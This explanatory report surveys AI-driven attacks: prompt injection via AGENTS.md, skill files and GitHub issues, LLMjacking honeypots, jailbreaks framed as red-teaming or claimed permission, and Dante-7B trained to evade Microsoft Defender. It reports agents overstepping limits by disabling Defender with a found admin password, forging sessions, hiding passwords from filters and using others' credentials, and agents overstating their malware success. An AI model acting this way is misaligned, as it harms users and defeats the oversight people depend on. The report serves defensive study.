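OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to keep the malicious skills it trained into the model away from people who would use them. The vending-machine test is a good argument for this. An outsider with little skill might be able to use GPT-Red, a description of a company's agent and a practice copy of that agent to do the same to a system where an attack would do more harm. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) had already warned that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse.

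*Claudini* releases its code and all the attack algorithms its agents discovered. The paper argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy only helps attackers who would find them anyway. It also predicts little serious misuse, because the algorithms need the target's parameters and are not dramatically stronger than earlier ones.

The need for a model's parameters does protect commercial models, but not open-weight ones. It also doesn't justify the other two projects, whose attacks need only the access that any customer has. Chen and colleagues have released EvoSynth's code, and Yuan and colleagues plan to release AgenticRed's code and its best systems. Both teams acknowledge that criminals could misuse their work and judge that the benefits outweigh the harms, but they don't try to estimate the size of either.

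Publishing an attack can also give the next agent material to build on, an effect that none of the three teams weighs. The agents in *Claudini* and AgenticRed did better when they had more of the earlier methods to start from. This is as useful to a developer testing its own model as it is to a criminal. The developer benefits more if it can patch its model quickly, but leaving the model in use unchanged favors the criminal.

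Keeping an attacker secret protects people only to the extent that others can't get an equally good one. Wallace and colleagues have published the outline of GPT-Red's training, but few organizations could afford to repeat it, and weaker targets can be attacked without it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that chooses among more than 45 known attacks when a user explains in ordinary language what to test. It succeeded in about 85 per cent of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout without its users writing any code. Withholding GPT-Red therefore matters most for well-defended systems, where the known attacks mostly fail.

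But keeping GPT-Red secret also prevents outside researchers from using it to test their own agents or to check whether other companies' models resist it as well as GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI could partly address this by running GPT-Red on other organizations' systems at their request and giving them the results. It has already done this on a small scale by disclosing the vending machine's weaknesses, and new safeguards are now being tested.

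## Have AI systems been turned against each other outside the laboratory?

Attackers have manipulated other people's AI systems outside the laboratory, and some of these attacks did damage. In most documented cases, though, a person appears to have written the manipulation. Some attackers have sent jailbreaks to models they were using without permission, and others have planted instructions in files that coding agents read. In one case from early 2026, a bot that claimed to run on a Claude model tried to manipulate a second Claude model, which refused.

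### The agent that Symantec caught

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a *honeypot*, a decoy that looks vulnerable and records what attackers do to it. This one imitated an AI model that its owner had left open to the internet. One group of attackers sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent, expecting a real model to carry them out, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

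The attackers had an agent's program and tools but needed someone else's model to choose each step. The model's owner would pay for the computing, and the attackers would have no account of their own for an AI company to ban. Security researchers call this kind of hijacking *LLMjacking*.

The instructions came with about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet for targets, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling infected computers. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the model had permission to take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. Its orders were to keep finding targets, infect them and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Some of the tools searched for other exposed models and for leaked access keys, so a hijacked model could have helped find others to hijack.

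The operators wanted the agent to work on commercial models too, so they included a jailbreak with several layers. It described reading passwords and keys as ordinary programming work. It also told the model to play a fictional companion devoted to the operator, treated any refusal as a betrayal, and banned words that often appear in refusals. The persona experiments of 2023 had already used this kind of role-play. The operators prepared the text in advance, whereas PAIR and TAP adapt their messages to the target model's replies.

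It is unclear whether the jailbreak would have worked on a real model. The decoy recorded the request but did not run the tools, so the capture shows only what the operators intended. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says that Symantec's report does not give the number of attackers or victims. The article also says that the attackers stole login details, but the other accounts don't support this. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers said they had no evidence that the tool had been used in large real attacks.

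Infosecurity Magazine reports that the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests between its launch and Symantec's report of 21 October. Most were searches for open models or exposed settings files, or attempts to use stolen keys. The total therefore measures how many people and programs look for unprotected AI services, and is little evidence of how active this agent was.

### Running attacks on a stranger's model

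Zenity Labs, a security research group, reports that its honeypots caught three similar operators between March and May 2026. One sent 140,000 characters of instructions for an AI agent designed to test websites for weaknesses, and aimed the agent at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering the agent. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Another operator loaded 150 attack tools but named no target. The third replaced the standing instructions of OpenAI's Codex with a persona meant to prevent refusals, then sent only test messages such as "hello".

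Two years earlier, thieves were using stolen models mainly to run chatbots. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a 2024 honeypot in which the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own cloud account. The hijackers sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly for sexual role-play, and used Claude 3 Sonnet most. Real models answered the prompts, and Permiso could read the answers. The exchanges suggested that the hijackers were running a chatbot service and using jailbreaks to get past the models' content filters. This is better evidence than Symantec's that a prepared jailbreak worked on a stolen model, although the content was very different.

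In early 2026, the security companies SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). About half could carry out actions as well as generate text. Ollama does not require a password by default, so an attacker who finds an exposed server can use it without exploiting a software flaw.

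### Instructions planted in files

Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they are working. Developers use it for standing instructions, such as how to test a program before changing it. The agent trusts the file but can't tell who put it there. If a website has saved an AGENTS.md file in a user's downloads folder, and the user asks a coding agent to tidy that folder, the agent may follow the website's instructions as if they were the user's.

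TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which let someone use an account without its password. The company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file arrived, but suspected that the customer's browser had saved it from a compromised website.

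The researchers reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They see no bug to fix, because the agents are supposed to follow these files. They advise keeping agents out of the Downloads folder and leaving approval steps switched on.

Malicious instruction files also seem to be getting more common. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) reports a steady rise since the start of the year in risky or malicious "skill" files, which are used to teach agents particular tasks. People had submitted these files to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. One contained instructions to send the user's keys to an outside server as "maintenance" without telling the user. It had been active for nearly two months without any antivirus product flagging it.

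These submissions don't show how many agents followed the instructions. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra note that some samples may have been harmless, and growing use of skill files would produce more submissions even if the malicious share stayed the same.

Cline is a coding agent whose developers used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In February 2026, attackers planted a prompt injection in the title of a report, which let them steal the key for publishing new versions of Cline. They used the key to release a version that also installed a different agent, OpenClaw. About 4,000 developers' systems received it in eight hours, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. The attackers could have used the same key to distribute malware, which might have done more harm than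 an unwanted agent.

Microsoft (2026) began investigating the GitHub version of Claude Code after seeing injection attempts in public projects. It found that an agent reading an outsider's text could also read a file containing secret keys. Anthropic has since blocked access to that file.

A field test suggests that an attacker may need little persuasion to get AI coding agents to install untrusted code. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. Researchers found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that the researchers registered a few of these names and supplied packages that contacted their server when run. A computer at a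 Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more contacts followed from other large companies and startups.

The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. The researchers had only taken over names that the llms.txt files already mentioned. They had not written the files or hidden a jailbreak in them. Agents on real corporate networks installed the packages because a website referred to them.

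Laboratory demonstrations have shown how an agent might also hide its actions. NVIDIA built a malicious software library that writes its own AGENTS.md file when it detects Codex. The file instructs Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. The AI Now Institute used a similar weakness to hijack Claude Code and Codex while they were checking software for security flaws, a task that requires them to read unvetted code.

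### A bot against an AI reviewer

The case that most resembles one model attacking another began on 20 February 2026, when someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Over the next ten days, it attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and others.

Most of these attacks exploited projects that automatically ran outsiders' code with the project's own privileges, and did not target an AI. But the ambient-code project used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. According to Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, the bot proposed replacing CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, with a version containing instructions for the reviewer to deface the project's front page and post a fake approval.

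The reviewer loaded the altered file as trusted instructions, but it recognized the attack, refused and posted a warning. The bot then disguised similar instructions as the project's review policy, and the reviewer refused again. Limits on the reviewer's tools would have prevented it from changing any files even if it had been fooled. It could still post comments, so only its refusal prevented the fake approval.

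*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two more refusals. The bot hid injections in two problem reports that a Claude-based tool was supposed to pass to the right team. In the first, it asked the tool to label every open report, and in the second, to edit the list of people responsible for the code. Both injections mentioned defensive instructions from the tool's own prompt, so whoever wrote them had studied the target. Claude ignored the injections and sorted the reports as usual.

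Four refusals in four attempts are limited evidence of safety. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker has a 21.7 per cent chance of at least one successful injection in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. The chance against Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, is 58.4 per cent in ten attempts. If those ten attempts are independent, each has about an 8 per cent chance of success, so even Haiku 4.5 would refuse four in a row about 70 per cent of the time.

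Datadog also had an AI system checking proposed changes for malicious code. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the bot's first malicious change to another Datadog project. The bot's command had run 16 seconds before the alert, but it failed. A second command worked 18 minutes later, and the bot added a harmless change to a side copy of the code. Ordinary restrictions did more than the AI's alert to limit the damage. They protected the main copy, and no secrets leaked.

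### Turning developers' own agents against them

The bot did the most damage to Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. Cohen (2026) reports in *Hackerbot-Claw* that the attacker stole an access key, made the project private and deleted 97 published releases. The attacker also published a tampered version of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor.

This extension targeted AI systems on the developers' computers. It tried to start five coding agents with their permission checks switched off, and gave each a prompt of about 2,000 words. The prompt presented the theft of passwords and keys as a compliance investigation that the agent had a legal duty to complete. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms that the extension contained code for using a local AI agent to collect and send out sensitive information.

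The number of victims is unknown. A later version of the prompt directed agents to publish the stolen information on GitHub, in a new project with a fixed name under the victim's account. Cohen found no public projects with that name. Perhaps nobody installed that version, or the information left by another route. The campaign's success is also uncertain, since Sharma's article variously gives the number of projects breached as four, five and six out of seven.

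It is also unclear how much of this the AI did. The bot once uploaded changes 11 seconds after copying a project, which suggests heavy automation. But Cohen found that someone had started 10 of the 69 recorded runs of the account's profile software by hand, at fairly regular times of day. Soon after the theft from Trivy, the profile began updating less often, which made the account less conspicuous. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and methods, and a language model wrote and delivered the attacks.

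If that is right, one model probably wrote manipulative text for another. But the evidence is circumstantial. The claim about Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the account's own profile, and no one has published a record of what the attacking model did. The person in charge could have written the injections and used the model only to deliver them.

### Prompts that spread from agent to agent

A *self-spreading prompt* is an injection that gets an agent to copy it to places where other agents will read it. Suppose a choir's email assistant reads a message that tells it to recommend a brand of throat sweets and to repeat these instructions in every reply. If the members' assistants also follow the instructions, the advertisement can spread through the choir without its author sending another message.

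Researchers demonstrated two self-replicating prompt attacks in 2024. Morris II targeted AI email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread among agents working together. The researchers ran both attacks in systems they had set up themselves.

Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a 2025 research project, applied the idea to coding agents. A prompt injection in one project got an agent to download and run a program, which then inserted the injection into the developer's other projects. When a second developer opened one of those projects with a different agent, the process could start again. Because the program did much of the copying, the prompt only had to get each new agent to run it. The project included a safety switch to prevent accidents.

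GPT-Red's self-replicating injections, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, spread only in simulations.

Criminals have achieved something similar with ordinary malware. Tenable, a security company, describes malware that adds a command to the start-up settings of coding agents, which runs whenever the developer begins a session. The malware uses these settings both to stay on the machine and to spread. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions would not stop this malware, because it doesn't depend on the model following them.

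Agents can also influence one another without an outside attacker. In the tests linked to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models reportedly built a forum to coordinate their work, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

### Where the field record differs from the laboratory

The Cline and Trivy attacks closely resemble laboratory prompt injections because an outsider put text where an agent would read it and tried to make the agent act against its user. They differ mainly in who or what prepared the text. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red found its injections, including those it used on a working vending machine, through training and practice. The injections used outside the laboratory appear to have taken much less effort.

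Real attackers' jailbreaks also tend to be simple. Cisco Talos, a group that studies cyberattacks, examined attackers' prompts to coding agents including Claude Code, Gemini and Codex. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes Talos's August 2026 finding that most attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. An attacker who can succeed this way has little reason to set up an attacker model, a judge and a branching search.

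None of these cases clearly shows a model inventing a new jailbreak during an attack on a stranger's model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a honeypot records the text it receives but usually can't show whether a person or a model wrote it. The company running the target model may see a long series of revised requests, but it may not know what produced them either, and it has little reason to publish them.

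Timing can help show whether an attacker is a model or a person, because a model can read a refusal and send a detailed new attempt within seconds, which a person can't. In the ambient-code attack, about 12 minutes passed between the first injection and the subtler second one, long enough for either a person or a model to have rewritten the injection.

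## How is AI used to get malware past endpoint security?

An attacker can test malware on a private copy of endpoint security software and revise the malware after each alert. AI can now do much of this work. In 2025, a researcher trained a small language model to write malware, and about 8 per cent of its programs got past Microsoft's endpoint security product. In 2026, Sophos found criminals using several AI agents for the same purpose. It is unclear how well the criminals' malware worked.

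### Using the detector's verdict as a score

Anyone who can see a detector's verdicts can use them to score attempts to get past it. Suppose a florist's newsletter keeps landing in customers' spam folders. The florist can open an account with the same email provider, send drafts to it and note which ones reach the inbox, all without knowing how the spam filter works. A program could do the same, changing the wording a little each time and keeping the changes that help.

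The speed of the search depends on how much the florist learns from each verdict. Say the newsletter involves ten choices with two options each, such as whether to put an exclamation mark in the subject line. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible newsletters. If only one of them passes, and the florist sees only "inbox" or "spam", finding it takes about 500 tries on average. If the filter also showed how many of the ten choices were right, the florist could change one choice at a time, keep each change that raised the count, and finish within 11 tries.

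Endpoint software usually reveals some information beyond whether it caught a program. It may raise several alerts about the program and rate the severity of each, so an attacker can tell when a new version triggers fewer or less severe alerts than the last, even if the software caught both.

*Training Specialist Models*, a 2025 post from Outflank, which sells attack tools to red teams, explains why malware evasion suits AI training. It cites a rule of thumb from OpenAI researcher Jason Wei that a task is easier to train a model on when a program can check the results objectively, quickly, reliably and in large numbers, and can rank partial successes. Malware evasion does well on all of these criteria, and an attacker can test malware directly against the security product they want to evade. Jailbreaking does worse because the judge is usually another model, which may mistake a useless answer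 for a dangerous one.

A program that crashes immediately raises no alerts, so a search that rewards only the absence of alerts may produce malware that does nothing.

### From file classifiers to Microsoft Defender

Researchers were using detectors' verdicts to train evasion tools before language models could write useful programs. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues trained an agent, much simpler than today's language-model agents, to alter malicious Windows files until a machine-learning classifier passed them. The agent chose from a list of changes intended to keep the file working. It learned from the classifier's verdicts which sequences of changes tended to succeed, without needing to know how the classifier worked.

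The classifier in that research examined files without running them. EDR is harder to get past because it also watches what a program does, so a file that looks harmless can still raise an alert as soon as it starts.

Kyle Avery of Outflank trained Dante-7B, a language model that writes whole programs designed to start other malicious code without being detected by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product. During training, a program that worked earned a higher reward if it raised fewer or milder Defender alerts.

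More than 8 per cent of Dante's programs worked and raised no alert. Mott gives Avery's figures for two general models in *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. The last column of the table shows what these rates would mean over eight tries if the tries were independent.

| Model | Success per try | At least one success in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Dante-7B | About 8% | About 49% |
| Anthropic's model | Under 1% | Under 8% |
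| DeepSeek's model | Under 0.5% | Under 4% |

Avery also gave Dante eight tries per request, which improved its results substantially. Each program costs a fraction of a cent to generate, and at an 8 per cent success rate an attacker would need 12 or 13 on average to get one that works. Testing a program takes longer than generating it, since a full test can last several minutes.

Programs that didn't work counted as failures, as did those that Defender caught, so the general models' low rates don't mean that Defender caught more than 99 per cent of their malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost matched Dante at writing code that compiled, or could be turned into a runnable program, but it fell behind quickly after that. Refusals therefore can't explain much of the gap, and ordinary programming mistakes probably caused some of it.

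Dante is about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it beat. According to Windows Central, Avery spent about three months on the project and $1,500 to $1,600 on training. Avery wrote no example malware for it and left the few examples known to evade Defender out of the training data, so Dante must have learned to evade Defender mainly from the score.

Outflank concludes that anyone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product themselves. This is true of the evasion, but training also requires a reliable automatic test, and Avery, a specialist, needed months. Others can skip this work by downloading the finished model, which Avery published.

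The 8 per cent figure applies only to Microsoft Defender as it was in mid-2025. Microsoft can also download Dante and could use the programs it writes to improve Defender. But Dante's score was still rising when Avery stopped training to save money, so more training would probably have raised it further. The test also covered only the start of an intrusion. An intruder who then steals passwords or copies files gives Defender more chances to raise an alert.

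The general models in the comparison are now several generations old, so Dante's lead over them is weak evidence of how it compares with current ones. In *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis*, a post for the security company SpecterOps, Chester (2026) reports that newer models can help analyse how endpoint products detect malware, but still considers those products necessary.

### The criminals' laboratory

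Unlike Avery, who was demonstrating what a model could do, the criminals that Sophos described in June 2026 were preparing for real intrusions. Sophos links their work to known data thefts and to attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 handled the main operations and set rules for the other agents. One of these tested malware against endpoint products, while others did supporting jobs such as writing documentation and preparing test machines. Their instructions were to read security researchers' articles, pick out the attack techniques, reproduce them in the lab and report the results.

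The project produced nearly 80 modules, which are interchangeable parts of a program for generating malware, and used them to test more than 70 techniques. Many of these techniques seem to have come from the published articles. *Claudini*'s agents had also made most of their progress by recombining published methods. If agents can quickly turn each new article into a working test, vendors have less time to respond before criminals try the technique.

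People remained in charge throughout. Sophos describes AI's role in developing the malware as limited, mainly coordinating the work and supporting experiments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that the malware contained no AI, so it would have run on a victim's computer without a model choosing its next step.

The part of the project that most resembled an autonomous AI was a tool for exploring a company's network. It chose each action from a fixed list based on what earlier actions had found, and it wasn't a language model either. An investigator who saw only its network activity could easily have attributed it to an AI agent.

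Sophos says AI sped up the work but doesn't estimate by how much. A skilled team could have read the same articles and built the same modules by hand, so the case doesn't show that AI let the criminals do anything they couldn't have done more slowly without it.

### Did the modules work?

The agents at first reported that most modules failed. After several rounds of revision, they reported almost universal success against the endpoint products. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this, and could not explain the discrepancy.

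The claim could be true. If each version of a module had the same 8 per cent chance of getting through as one of Dante's programs, and the agents tried 50 independent versions, about 98 per cent of modules would get through at least once. But getting through once is much less useful to a criminal than getting through reliably, and a summary that reports only the best result doesn't distinguish between the two.

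The agents may also have overestimated their success. Kritz and colleagues found that attacking models often overrate their own attacks when they score themselves. An agent might have counted a module as a success because it raised no alert, when the module had failed to run. Avery's training avoided this by separately checking that each program worked. Sophos doesn't report whether the criminals' agents did the same.

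The criminals aimed their malware at software from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, but Sophos describes dedicated test machines only for its own product and CrowdStrike's. The agents' claim is therefore hardest to assess for Microsoft's software.

Sophos found the laboratory because at least some of the malware failed to evade detection. One of the test machines had been set up under a Sophos customer's account, and its alerts reached the company's analysts. The alerts covered only the modules that were detected, but the investigators also found the project's stored code and documents, which gave them a much fuller view.

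The discovery suggests a problem for anyone who tests malware against a commercial product. If the test machine is online, the product may send the vendor a record of each attempt. Disconnecting the machine keeps the attempts private but removes any analysis the vendor does in the cloud, where Defender runs its larger models. Malware that passes the offline test may then be detected on a victim's computer.

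### "Red-teaming" as an excuse

The criminals described their project as a red-team framework. Sophos thinks they probably chose this label to get around Claude's safeguards against helping with malware. If so, they jailbroke one AI system to help them evade others, including the machine-learning models in the endpoint products.

The excuse was simple and resembled the claims of permission that Cisco Talos found in other attackers' prompts. It is hard to counter because real red teams ask for the same work. Avery cites refusals as one reason for wanting a private model, since a professional tester can't build automated tools on a model that may refuse at any moment. A developer whose model refuses all such requests will lose legitimate customers, some of them to models with no safeguards, but a safeguard that accepts the excuse from anyone does very little. Checking the customer's identity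 would help more than examining the wording of the request, although a criminal can still use a stolen account or an open-weight model.

### What the companies have to sell

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Sophos sells endpoint security, and its post recommends deploying EDR and lists the Sophos protections that apply. Sophos also has an interest in doubting the agents' success, because they claimed to have beaten one of its own products. But its finding that the AI's role was limited is more believable, because a company that wanted only to frighten customers would be unlikely to stress it.

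Outflank has the opposite interest, because it sells evasion tools, and its post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. A high success rate would have been good advertising, so the modest 8 per cent is fairly credible. The comparison with general models deserves more caution, because Avery designed the test and trained Dante, but not the other models, for that task. SpecterOps also sells red-team services and benefits when customers doubt that endpoint software is enough.

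### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell and sees incidents across many industries, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The attackers were using agent software originally built for red-teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

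The agency found that these programs worked faster and searched more thoroughly than unaided human attackers, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. But they exploited only known weaknesses, with tools that a typical attacker could already get, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC had similarly predicted that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fixes.

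*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina that took little effort. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, who described the case, said attackers can easily overcome the safeguards on older open models, if necessary by starting a new session and trying again.

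The NCSC's judgement mainly concerns how attackers get into internet-facing systems rather than endpoint evasion, but it fits the Sophos case, where the criminals used AI to work through published techniques more quickly.

Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to recognize a group by its tools. Lists of known malicious files also miss this malware, even when its methods are familiar. Defenders then depend more on software that monitors how programs behave, the kind Avery and the criminals were trying to evade.

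The attacks in the autumn of 2026 were "not novel", but AI can do more than attackers were doing then. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that researchers using AI had recently discovered two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites rely on. On 1 December, a week after its post on familiar weaknesses, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency was reacting to two models that had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and it called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The cheap models used in the November attacks may have been much less capable than these two.

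For now, the agent programs behind those attacks are also noisy. They try many things in quick succession, which gives defenders many chances to notice them. Martin reports that the NCSC warns this may change if developers of future programs prioritize stealth. In Avery's experiment, a model trained to avoid alerts learned to raise fewer of them, which shows one way this could happen. The criminals in the Sophos case were already using AI agents to develop tools meant to work undetected inside victims' networks.

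## Do ordinary AI agents switch off security software?

The criminals in the Sophos case set out to get past endpoint software, but an agent with an ordinary job can also end up working against that software if it blocks the agent's task. In a simulation published in March 2026, an agent switched off Windows Defender to finish a download. The study doesn't report how often this happened, and the agent's instructions pushed it hard to finish. On real computers, coding agents often set off detection rules written for human intruders, mostly while doing harmless work, which makes a hostile agent harder to pick out.

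### The agent on the backup server

Irregular, which tests AI models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, built a network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and gave AI agents routine jobs there. In one scenario in Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), an agent ran a Windows backup server. When employees sent it a link on Slack, it downloaded the file. The agent could write and run its own commands in a sandbox, and Windows Defender checked the server for malware.

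The agent's standing instructions didn't mention security. They described the server as critical and the downloads as urgent, and ended with "Don't accept errors for any reason, and ensure that downloads succeed!"

In the test, an attacker who had got into the company's Slack sent the agent a link to malware, with a plain request to download it. Defender blocked the file. The agent tried to turn off Defender's protection, but its account lacked the necessary rights. It then looked through the scripts in its tool folder and found an administrator's password in one unrelated to downloads. It used that password to turn off the protection and saved the malware on the next attempt.

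The attacker wanted the malware on the server, but nobody told the agent to tamper with Defender. Turning off a security product is cruder than evading it the way Dante's programs did, and a security team can set an alert for the shutdown. Irregular's account doesn't mention anyone monitoring the server.

### A forged session and a hidden password

In another scenario, a lead agent passed research requests to an analyst agent. A user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which appeared only in a restricted report on MegaCorp's internal wiki. The analyst found it had no access, apologized and gave up. But the lead agent had instructions not to take no for an answer, and it sent the analyst back with increasingly frantic orders, including an invented claim that the board was furious. The analyst then read the wiki software's source code, found a secret key in it, used the key to forge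 an administrator's login session and fetched the report.

In the last scenario, an author agent drafted social media posts and a reviewer agent published them. A malicious user demanded a post containing login details and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs. In some, the author agent talked the reviewer out of its objections, and when a filter for sensitive data blocked the post, the two agents tried to disguise the password. Their most elaborate method, rarely used, was to hide the password in the text where a reader wouldn't see it.

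The author in effect jailbroke the reviewer, although no one had set the author up as an attacker model. Much of its argument came from the user's lie about management.

### How often did it happen?

Irregular doesn't give the number of runs for any scenario, or the number in which the agents misbehaved. Its full report describes one case of an agent disabling Defender, and says a refusal is likely when Defender blocks the file. Its shorter summary reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" across the three scenarios.

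Without counts of successes and total runs, nobody can estimate the risk, compare scenarios or check whether changing the instructions reduces it. A success rate of one in ten would be alarming for any company with such an agent, while one in a thousand would still matter to a company with thousands of agents.

The report doesn't name the models either, describing them only as public models from leading developers. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* says they came from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't say which model did what. So the results can't show whether one developer's safety training was better than another's, or whether the models that companies use now would behave the same way.

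The agents also needed more prompting than the summary suggests. Its claim that no adversarial prompting was involved is true of the wiki scenario, but in the social media scenario the user lied to the agents and threatened that the company would lose money.

### Did the set-up invite the behaviour?

Irregular attributes the behaviour to four things that often occurred together:

- The agents could run any command they liked.
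- Their instructions encouraged them to persist.
- Error messages and mentions of security prompted them to look for weaknesses.
- Pairs of agents that couldn't proceed pushed each other to extremes.

These are plausible causes, but Irregular doesn't report running the scenarios without any of them. A sceptic could say that the designers told the agents to overcome every obstacle and put a way around the obstacle within reach, which the agents then used. The administrator's password was in the folder of tools that the agent had to use. The wiki's error page included an invitation to report security vulnerabilities and a pointer to a list of earlier ones.

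Irregular replies that such instructions are standard practice because they make agents finish more tasks. This is partly convincing, since many developers do tell agents to work around errors, but fewer would tell one agent to be "ruthless" with another. Irregular also says that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards, including giving agents only the access they needed. That is hard to reconcile with leaving an administrator's password in a file the agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice.

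According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said their agents had escaped from Irregular's test environment in other incidents. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration that let its agents reach the public internet. These incidents are a reason to want other researchers to repeat the MegaCorp experiment, though they don't show that its transcripts are wrong.

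The result is worrying even on the sceptic's reading. A sensible employee who was told not to accept errors would not take that as permission to disable the antivirus software, but in the experiment at least one widely available model sometimes did. The experiment doesn't show how likely this is under calmer instructions.

Better-controlled studies of milder behaviour suggest that the wording of the instructions matters a lot. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks in which they could easily do more than the user wanted. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four agents also deleted an old file containing the only copy of some passwords still in use. For some of the tasks, the researchers ran Claude Code with and without a passage stating what the user had authorized, and changed nothing else. It overstepped in 17.1 per cent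 of the runs without the passage and in none of the runs with it.

This partly supports the sceptic, since a few sentences changed the result so much. But Irregular added encouragement, whereas Qu and colleagues removed a limit, and their agents overstepped without being urged to.

*SNARE* (2026) found similar overstepping on 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks, across four agent products with several models. Both this study and the one by Qu and colleagues used tasks designed to bring out the behaviour, so their rates don't apply to everyday work.

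The closest evidence on passwords comes from Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had another model continue it, simulating both the user's messages and the computer's responses. In one version, the user asked the agent to submit some code, the agent's own login failed, and a colleague's login was in a nearby file. Three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3) used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

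The sessions gave few signs of being a test. A judge model rated the continued sessions realistic about as often as the original ones, and no agent explicitly wrote that it was being tested.

Even a 3 per cent misuse rate would give about a 78 per cent chance of at least one misuse in 50 independent occasions. Agents have also used strangers' credentials outside such tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents searched the web for exposed API keys, which give software access to online services, and used them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data were meant for publication, and the agents had bypassed only the site's restrictions on bots.

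None of these studies tested whether an agent would switch off security software. Irregular's experiment is evidence that it can happen, but how likely it is in an ordinary office is unknown.

### What coding agents set off on real computers

Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos recorded which of its Windows detection rules fired on activity that coding agents had started on customers' machines, where researchers had not set the tasks. Rules against credential access (attempts to get at stored passwords and keys) accounted for 56.2 per cent of the blocking, and rules against running suspicious programs and commands accounted for 28.8 per cent.

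These percentages are based on the number of machines on which a rule fired, not the number of events. They cover only activity that Sophos blocked, so they don't mean that 56.2 per cent of agents tried to get passwords. Sophos doesn't give the total number of machines or agents, so it's unclear how often an agent does something that a rule would block.

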